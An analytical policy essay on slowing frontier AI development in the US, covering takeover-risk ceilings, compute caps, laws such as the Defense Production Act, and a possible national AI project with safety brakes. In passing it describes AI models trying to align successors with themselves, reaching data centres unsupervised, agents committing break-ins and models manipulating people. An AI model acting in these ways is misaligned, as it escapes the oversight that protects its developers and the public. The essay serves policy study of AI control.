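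The project's example allows each company an average risk of about 1% per month. Three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months, and if the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is

0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60.

The total risk is therefore about 40%. (Adding up 51 risks of 1% would give 51%, which is too high, because it counts some cases in which more than one company would have lost control.)

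The project assumes the dangerous stage would last about seventeen months at full speed, but the ceiling is meant to make it longer. If the slowdown added a year, there would be roughly 90 company-months, and a constant 1% risk in each would give a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the ceiling would have to be just under 0.6% a month. A monthly limit alone does not determine how much danger the country has accepted, so the law would also need to limit the total.

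Even 1% a month is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure would permanently disempower humanity. The project chose such a high figure because it fears that even this would be hard to achieve during very fast progress. Labs would need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than they expected, or for a model caught trying to reach the data centre without supervision.

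A risk ceiling has advantages over a simple speed limit. If a lab catches a model trying to align its successor with itself, slowing down helps a little, but withdrawing the model helps much more, and a ceiling rewards the lab for withdrawing it. A ceiling also rewards labs for agreeing to use safer methods that need ten times as much compute. But it gives them less reason to do safety research that will pay off only years later.

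A lab can comply by persuading the assessors that its takeover risk is low. Unlike a count of chips, an estimate of that risk can't be checked against records, so companies would push for low numbers, and a government could push for a high one against a company it disliked. METR's report on the risks from frontier models gave no numerical estimates.

Westover thinks these problems make risk assessment the wrong basis for a slowdown for now. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would rely on loose judgement and companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". Westover compares the approach to braking a car only when it is close to a cliff. Westover would instead limit research compute or impose a six-month wait, and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

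That argument seems to get the order of steps right. In 2027, a government can count chips and check the dates of models with imperfect auditors, but it can't yet test whether an assessor who says 1% should have said 5%.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei arranges the steps in his September plan by who has to agree to them. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. They would check that the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

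Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying. Amodei says some steps may be much harder than others and countries need not take them strictly in order.

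Inspectors who work inside the companies, as embedded evaluators do, could enforce all four of the AI Futures Project's orders, though their presence alone wouldn't slow anyone down. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will admit several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

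A national slowdown resembles the second step, except that one government would set the limits and compel its companies to obey. Amodei proposes something closer to this in his November essay. Besides the waiting period, he wants labs to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects every use of it to be disputed.

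Narrower measures could begin before anyone agrees on how fast AI development should go. The AI Futures Project suggests trial runs in which labs devote 5–20% of their compute to published safety research. The government could also vet auditors in advance, and labs could tell outsiders about incidents and about any training that makes models seem safer than they are. Anthropic already publishes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

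### Why limits on training compute could miss the target

Governments often judge how dangerous a model might be by the amount of computation used to train it. California's frontier AI law, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To slow development, a government might simply forbid larger training runs.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that this would work. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years,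 so a fixed limit would restrain labs less and less.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for any plan that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair point, but a limit set just above 10²⁶ would still have let through several models at or near the frontier.

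A cap on all research compute works better, because labs also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Consistent with this, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run gains only two or three days if the research behind it continues.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as extra compute, but not gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

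Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch AI's index, the difference equals about 19 months of progress at the recent rate. A limit on loss would give labs a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods.

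### Do the companies gain from pacing rules?

Many of these proposals come from the companies that would have to obey them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors the same distance behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of such a benefit, since investors might have been relieved that the proposed rules were mild.

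Limits on compute could favour large companies. A smaller lab can now try to catch up by putting a larger share of its chips into research than the leader does. It would lose that option if every lab had to keep that share below 15%. The government could exempt labs well behind the frontier, but it would have to end the exemption before they caught up. In Larsen and Dean's example, the lab ends up with 2.7 times as much compute for paying customers, so a slowdown might increase profits for a while.

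A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check how much the rule would hold that company back, not a reason to dismiss it. The six-week delay to pretraining slows Anthropic's progress very little, and the 14-day wait only somewhat more. Even the wait Amodei wants Congress to require is at most a third as long as the AI Futures Project's nine months, as one would expect if companies wrote their own limits. But Amodei also asks for a government power to stop Anthropic's training runs, which a company that wanted only favourable publicity would hardly need to offer.

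Officials could accept the companies' technical help and still set the limits themselves. They would also need control over the inspectors. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic could keep evidence out of METR's public assessment, but an inspector enforcing a slowdown would need to be free to show the government everything, even if the public saw only a summary.

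## Which US laws could compel the companies to slow down?

No US law in force in December 2026 clearly lets the government order a lab to stop training a model or to train it more slowly. A president who wanted to do this at once would have to stretch a law written for something else, most likely the Defense Production Act, and a lab that objected could sue. The government has much clearer authority to demand information or control what crosses the border. A slowdown that lasted a year would probably need an act of Congress.

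The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and thinks the government could require pacing today with little setup time, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A reader objected on the project's blog that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, and that no statute mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability caps. Both could be right, because a president can sign an order quickly and the labs might obey it. The objection matters if a lab refuses and goes to court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which ranks the available laws by how useful they might be, also concludes that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation".

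### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. Priority orders, which are routine in defence procurement, require a company to serve the government before other customers. The much broader allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

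Priority orders could slow research only by taking chips away from it. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable. If the government ordered enough safety testing to fill 49% of that lab's chips, the lab could first use its idle chips (7%) and those that serve customers (19%), leaving about 41% of its compute for capability research. By Parrack's square-root rule, that research would run at 80% of its former speed. The government would also have to pay for the testing it ordered.

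An allocation order would be more direct. The president could find that AI chips are scarce and essential to national defence, as the DPA requires before he may control a civilian market, and then cap the share of chips that labs use to improve their models. A partial precedent dates from October 1942, when the War Production Board closed the country's non-essential gold mines to free miners and equipment for the war. The Board used the kind of wartime power on which Congress later modelled the DPA.

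But presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who calls the power's wording the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to increase supplies. Trump used it in June 2026 to replenish weapons after the war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026) and in October to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Grabow, in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), complains that the Act has become a general-purpose tool and that its definition of national defence keeps expanding. That breadth would help a government argue that fewer dangerous models make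 the country safer. But AEI's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI* finds no clear provision in the Act for stopping a domestic AI system.

A court would probably ask whether Congress had clearly granted such a power. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are sceptical when officials claim vast authority under an ambiguous old law. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA is explicitly a law for directing the economy, which helps the government, but that the government's case weakens the more a demand differs from priority access to an existing product. An order to leave chips idle would not require a lab to supply any product, so a lab that sued would probably have the better case.

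Section 705 of the Act is more useful in the short run because it lets the government demand records and reports. In a 2023 order, the Biden administration used the Act's information powers to make labs report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, but he or a later president could issue a similar one. Marsh thinks the government could probably use section 705 to get a detailed account of all the compute in the United States. A government needs that information before it can set a cap or judge whether a lab has kept to one, though collecting it wouldn't slow anyone down.

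Most of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The date was 30 September until a stopgap funding law passed by large majorities in both houses and took effect on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the committee's August text for that law, gives the new date. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years and change some of its powers.

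Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act, as it has at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the Act's powers lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A slowdown that relied on the Act could therefore end because of an unrelated budget dispute.

### Emergency powers and export law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency block or prohibit many kinds of transactions. But the threat behind the emergency must come largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A misaligned model that an American lab trains in Texas doesn't fit these conditions well. Government lawyers could cite the labs' foreign investors or the danger of Chinese theft, but a judge might see either argument as a pretext.

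In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. A ban is legally safer than a tariff in one respect, because the statute lists the power to "prohibit" transactions and never mentions tariffs. But the ruling shows that the Court won't read an emergency law broadly just because a president has declared an emergency. IEEPA also contains an exception for information, the Berman Amendment, which AEI thinks would make it hard to shut down computer programs. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exception.

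The Commerce Department has a related power to block information technology that comes from foreign adversaries. It used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, and then to keep Chinese software out of new cars. The department could stop a lab from buying Chinese equipment, but it could block almost nothing at an American lab that uses American and Taiwanese chips.

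Export law has the strongest precedent, since the White House used it in June 2026 to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. It also applies inside US labs. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the Commerce Department required a licence for the methods used to train frontier models, labs would have to keep many of their foreign researchers away from that work until it granted the licences.

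That would slow research within weeks, and the lab would have trouble fighting it, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. It would also be a bad way to run a slowdown, because it would exempt citizens and permanent residents whatever they were working on, affect each lab differently depending on its staff's immigration status, and push some researchers into foreign labs. It makes more sense as an emergency measure against one dangerous model if the aim is to stop the model from spreading, though an American team could still use the model in-house to build its successor.

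### Secrecy orders and consumer protection

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Several thousand such orders are in force. An order also delays the patent, and the inventor can claim compensation. A lab can avoid the law by not applying for a patent on a training method, and even if it does apply, it can usually keep using the invention internally.

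The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To show that a practice is unfair, it has to prove substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents come closer to meeting this test than a speculative risk of AI takeover would. The FTC might get an order barring a lab from testing agents without proper containment. In privacy cases, it has even made companies delete algorithms built from improperly collected data.

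Deception is probably the easier charge. If a lab publicly promises to wait 14 days before it uses a new model, or to meet the standards in the September accord, and then secretly breaks that promise, the FTC can sue. This gives voluntary pledges some legal force. However, a lab could avoid such a suit by promising less, and a contested FTC case can take years.

### Government contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

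The government could refuse to buy from labs that exceed an agreed pace. In 2026, it tested the limits of its power as a customer, though it was trying to remove a company's safety restrictions.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he threatened to use the DPA unless Anthropic gave way by that Friday. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Courthouse News. Rozenshtein notes that the two threats fit together oddly, since one implies that the technology is essential to national defence and the other that it is a danger to it.

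That Friday, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Pentagon then imposed the label, so the courts never had to decide whether the DPA could force a lab to change its terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply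 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as such a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

The appeals ruling suggests that courts will give the Pentagon broad discretion over which AI the military and its contractors may use for Pentagon work, but the San Francisco ruling suggests that the government is less likely to win when it seems to be punishing a company for its views. A pacing condition that applied equally to every lab would therefore be easier to defend in court than one aimed at a single critic.

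Pentagon money gives the government less leverage. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion at the time, nearly two thousand times the size of its Pentagon contract. A lab that expected to gain a lead by racing could do without that money. The government could also attach conditions to federal land, power connections and permits for data centres, which labs might care about more.

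### How Congress took control of atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows how far Congress can go in controlling a technology. It created a civilian commission that owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone, even someone outside the government, thought of it. Private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress replaced the Act in 1954, and after that they still needed a licence.

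Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress had an easier job than it would have with AI, because the government had built the factories itself and so had few private owners to compensate. Uranium also has far fewer civilian uses than computer chips. The current Act offers little direct help in slowing AI, and the Institute for Law & AI ranks it among the less promising legal authorities. It might cover information about bomb design in a model, but not the model's ability to do AI research.

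The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the better model for a slowdown. It let private companies own reactors and profit from them, but they needed a regulator's approval to build or run one. A similar law for AI could require a licence for each frontier training run and leave the question of a full government takeover to a separate debate.

### What would the Constitution allow?

A president can't make up for a missing law by declaring that the country is in danger. In April 1952, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's test from the case, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved,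 weakest when Congress has refused, and in between when Congress has been silent.

Congress has said little about slowing AI. A title of the original Defense Production Act gave presidents the power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A lab's lawyers would cite that expiry if officials tried to take over its data centres.

The steel case also suggests how long an unlawful order might last. The government held the mills for 55 days, until the Court ruled. A lab today could ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant within days. Two months would be useful in an emergency but would cover only a small part of the slowdowns in earlier examples.

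Free speech is also an obstacle, though probably a smaller one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts still let the government regulate what code does, if the reason is unrelated to those ideas and the rule isn't much broader than necessary. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for models and secrecy rules for AI research, and says the amendment may give algorithms and outputs "some degree of protection".

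A cap on compute should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, since it applies whatever a model is trained to express. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. The AI Futures Project's rule that labs must publish their safety work might be too, because forcing people to speak also raises a First Amendment problem. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain a model against its maker's values would raise similar, unsettled questions.

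The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a temporary limit on how owners use their property is usually not a taking. After the government ordered gold mines to close in 1942, their owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed them nothing. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. These cases suggest that a year's limit on training would cost taxpayers little, especially if labs could still sell their existing models.

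Moving one company's chips to another, as the government does in *AI 2027*, could cost tens of billions of dollars. Marsh mentions a law that would explicitly let the government consolidate compute, but worries that it would escalate the race with China.

### Why can't the labs simply agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is among the clearest violations. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

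An agreement to limit competition can violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private group couldn't decide otherwise. An even closer parallel to AI pacing is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled. An agreement by labs to delay better models would look similar, although its purpose would be to prevent harm rather than to save money.

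Labs can jointly lobby for a binding limit without much antitrust risk, and they can probably also share information about security threats or set technical standards for safety tests. They can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying in advance that it doesn't intend to sue. But such a letter doesn't stop state attorneys general or private customers from suing, so the waiver Amodei asked for in September would fully protect the labs only if it came from a statute.

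Section 708, a little-known part of the Defense Production Act (DPA), might provide a way to slow the companies down. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors "to help provide for the national defense", and a company that follows such an agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The government used section 708 for medical supplies in August 2020, five months after it declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Section 708 is one of the few sections of the DPA that don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

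Nobody knows whether a court would accept that an agreement to develop less provides for national defence. The agreement would also be voluntary, so a lab could refuse to join or leave later. An antitrust exemption written for this purpose would be more reliable. It would have to override both state and federal antitrust laws, cover the pace of development but not prices or wages, require officials to attend the labs' discussions, and end on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

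### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers since at least 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a suggestion by a bipartisan group of senators to require licences for models above a certain amount of compute. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar labs from releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until they had complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold.

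In June 2026 Anthropic published its own legislative proposal. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. The proposal would still have let a lab keep training in private. Amodei's November plan would also cover training and internal use, so it comes much closer to a law that could enforce a slowdown.

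Bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. California, New York and Illinois already have laws that make labs disclose their safety practices. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its pacing proposals, but a state that tried to limit training would invite a federal challenge and might only move the data centres elsewhere.

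### What could the government do in days, in months and only by new law?

The table ranks the measures within each period by how well they would probably survive in court.

| When | Measure | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Demand records of compute and training under section 705 | None directly |
| Days | Use export law to restrict a named model | Small |
| Days | Order labs to idle chips under the DPA's allocation power | Large, until a court blocks it |
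| Months | Attach pacing conditions to federal contracts and permits | Modest; labs can decline |
| Months | Sponsor an agreement between labs under section 708 | Large if every lab joins |
| Months | Require export licences for training methods | Large but badly targeted |
| New law | Cap research compute or license training runs | Large and lasting |
| New law | Give inspectors a permanent right of entry | Makes the caps enforceable |
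| New law | Exempt pacing agreements fully from antitrust law | Large if every lab joins |

The legal weakness of the quick measures matters less if the labs want to slow down, because a court will only strike down an order that someone challenges. Most frontier labs have said they would accept common rules, but a single lab that preferred to race could sue, and it might well win a ruling that frees the others too. Even a power of doubtful legality can be useful as a threat, as Baker observed of the DPA, so a president might get several months of cooperation by promising not to use it.

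Wasil and colleagues think the government should halt a dangerous system within 48 hours of the first warning signs of an intelligence explosion. At present a president could try that only with an allocation order, which could face a lawsuit. Congress can act quickly after a shock. It passed the DPA within eleven weeks of North Korea's invasion of South Korea, and the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But even seven weeks is a long delay at the pace METR measured. Congress could avoid most of that delay by passing the powers in advance and letting them take effect only when a trigger is met.

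## Should the labs be merged into one government project?

A government can slow its labs without merging them, and a merger could easily speed up the race with China. Some people who want a slowdown are still attracted to a national project, in which the government runs or directs a single AI effort in place of competing companies, because one project should be simpler to stop than half a dozen companies.

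### What would a merger make easier?

Merging the American labs into one project would end the race between them. Whoever ran the project could move chips from capability research to safety research with a single instruction, and would have only one set of model weights to guard. If the safety team found something alarming, one person or board could order a halt without first persuading competitors to stop too.

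A single project could also keep its promises more easily. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project could set one threshold for stopping without worrying that another American lab would ignore it.

Fewer projects may also mean fewer chances of disaster. In the AI Futures Project's example of a risk ceiling, three companies that each create a 1% takeover risk per month for 17 months produce a total risk of about 40%. One project with the same monthly risk would produce about 16%, because 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84. But a merged project would have more chips and might take bigger steps, and if its monthly risk reached 3%, the total would again be about 40%. The calculation also assumes that the three companies would fail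 independently. If they all use similar methods and overlook the same problems, merging them would reduce the risk by less.

### From regulation to nationalisation

"Nationalisation" can refer to several arrangements, and many of them leave the companies in private hands.

| Form | Who owns the labs | Who can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Shareholders | A regulator, within limits set by law |
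| Minority stake or board seat | Mostly shareholders | The company's board |
| Government contract | Shareholders | The government, for the work it pays for |
| Joint venture | The labs together, perhaps with the government | The venture's board |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The president or an agency |

A government can have more control over a company than its ownership stake alone would give it. In 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI lab could let the government veto new training runs.

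The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army directed the work and hired companies such as DuPont to build and run the plants, rather than nationalising an industry.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress, as its top recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. MeriTalk reports that the Commission also wanted multiyear contracts and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. The Commission didn't ask for a merger, and the government could give funding and priority to several companies at once.

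Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a project shared by several countries. Such a project would need an agreement among governments, so it goes beyond a national slowdown.

### Did the United States move towards a merger in 2026?

The US government moved towards closer ties with the labs, but not towards merging them. The largest government programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

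The Genesis Mission pays for science that uses AI, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and leaves the frontier labs independent. Even so, the Chinese headline calls it the Manhattan Project of the AI era, echoing the US government's comparison. The White House also says on its site that America is in a race for superintelligence and "We intend to win it." Beijing would probably find a merger of the labs far more threatening than the Genesis Mission.

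Trump also became interested in the government owning part of the labs. On 5 June he told reporters that a partnership with them "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). In July, Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). The idea was still under discussion on 1 November, when Kyrylenko (2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*) objected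 that it would concentrate more power in Washington.

A 5% stake wouldn't let the government slow a lab, and it could make officials less willing to try. In early 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, a 5% stake in it would have been worth $19 billion. If investors expected a slowdown to hurt profits, ordering one would reduce the value of the government's stake.

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and says every major technological revolution leads to calls for it.

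### Would a merger speed up the race?

Merging the labs could increase the United States' lead, because pooling their chips would make research faster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that this speedup might reduce racing. A larger lead would let the United States slow down later.

In an invented example, three equal American labs each need 24 months to reach a dangerous level of capability, and China is six months behind. By Parrack's square-root rule, a merged lab with three times the compute would work about 1.7 times as fast.

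| Who merges their labs | US reaches the level | China reaches the level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Only the US | Month 14 | Month 30 | 16 months |
| Both countries | Month 14 | Month 17 | 3 months |

If the United States alone merges its labs, it gains ten months to work on safety with highly capable models. But China still reaches the dangerous level in month 30, so the merger gives the world no extra time in total. It only lets American researchers spend more of the existing time working with models close to that level.

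If China merges its labs too and speeds up by the same factor, everyone is worse off, because the dangerous level arrives much sooner in both countries and the United States has about half as long to prepare before China reaches it. China might gain more from a merger than the United States, since its compute is spread across more labs.

Forethought expects that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal American models. That is a judgement rather than a finding, and a shortage of chips might prevent China from keeping up. Forethought adds that China might try to slow the merged American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be slower than the table suggests because of bureaucracy and because fewer independent teams would try new ideas.

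*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters are right that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In that case, a rival that could steal the project's work would keep up with it, and a rival that couldn't would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded. Putting most of the country's AI research in one place would also make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

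They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose China thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States will hold back. China then does better to hold back if

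10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

The exact threshold means little because the numbers are invented, but the example shows why appearances matter. A national project with a legal duty to win would lower Beijing's estimate of *p*, even if American officials privately meant to slow down later. The officials could try to reassure Beijing by letting inspectors in, but that would conflict with the secrecy that makes many people want a national project.

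Katzke and Futerman also warn that extreme security could keep the best researchers away. Some might leave for foreign labs. Others might try to start a new frontier company at home, and the government would have to stop them or the domestic race would soon resume.

### How could Congress build brakes into the project?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to merge the labs, but proposes seven safety features for a project that merges them. The central feature is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would empower to forbid risky steps. The main historical precedent was much weaker. In 1945 four physicists advised a Manhattan Project committee on the use of the bomb, but the committee didn't have to follow their advice.

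The project's technical staff would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a large model. They would need further approval after pretraining, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. At each point, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

In an emergency, the next board meeting could come too late, so even a junior researcher could halt a training run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learnt to manipulate people. The researcher might then have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

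Other teams would check the project from inside:

- Auditors would look for weaknesses in its safety methods, perhaps under a special inspector general.
- Risk monitors would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not decide whether to accept it.
- A geopolitics division would track China's progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a threat of war.

The geopolitics division would be separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. Staff could challenge safety decisions anonymously through a representative. The project would also run a separate effort to develop ways of verifying a treaty, and it would limit how much AI may speed up its own research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up.

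These are sensible precautions, but nobody has tried them together. Hastings-Woodhouse, like Westover, doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, so a project that followed the rules strictly would probably have to pause.

### What would make an agency built to win slow down?

The Manhattan Project suggests that evidence that a rival is further behind than expected may not be enough to make a government project slow down. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project from the start, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, while the United States was still at war with Japan, and the first bomb was tested in July. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of the project's scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led it to take too many risks.

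An honest estimate might also show that China was close, and an agency ordered to win would then speed up. Forethought worries that a merger could make a pause politically harder even if the American lead had grown, because the government would have justified the project by the need to beat China. The agency's budget and its leaders' careers would depend on the same argument.

A warning from the safety team wouldn't necessarily stop the project either. The project's director would have to choose between risking a catastrophe that nobody could prove was coming and visibly losing ground to China. Private executives face much the same choice, but the director of a national project would at least not have to satisfy shareholders or keep customers.

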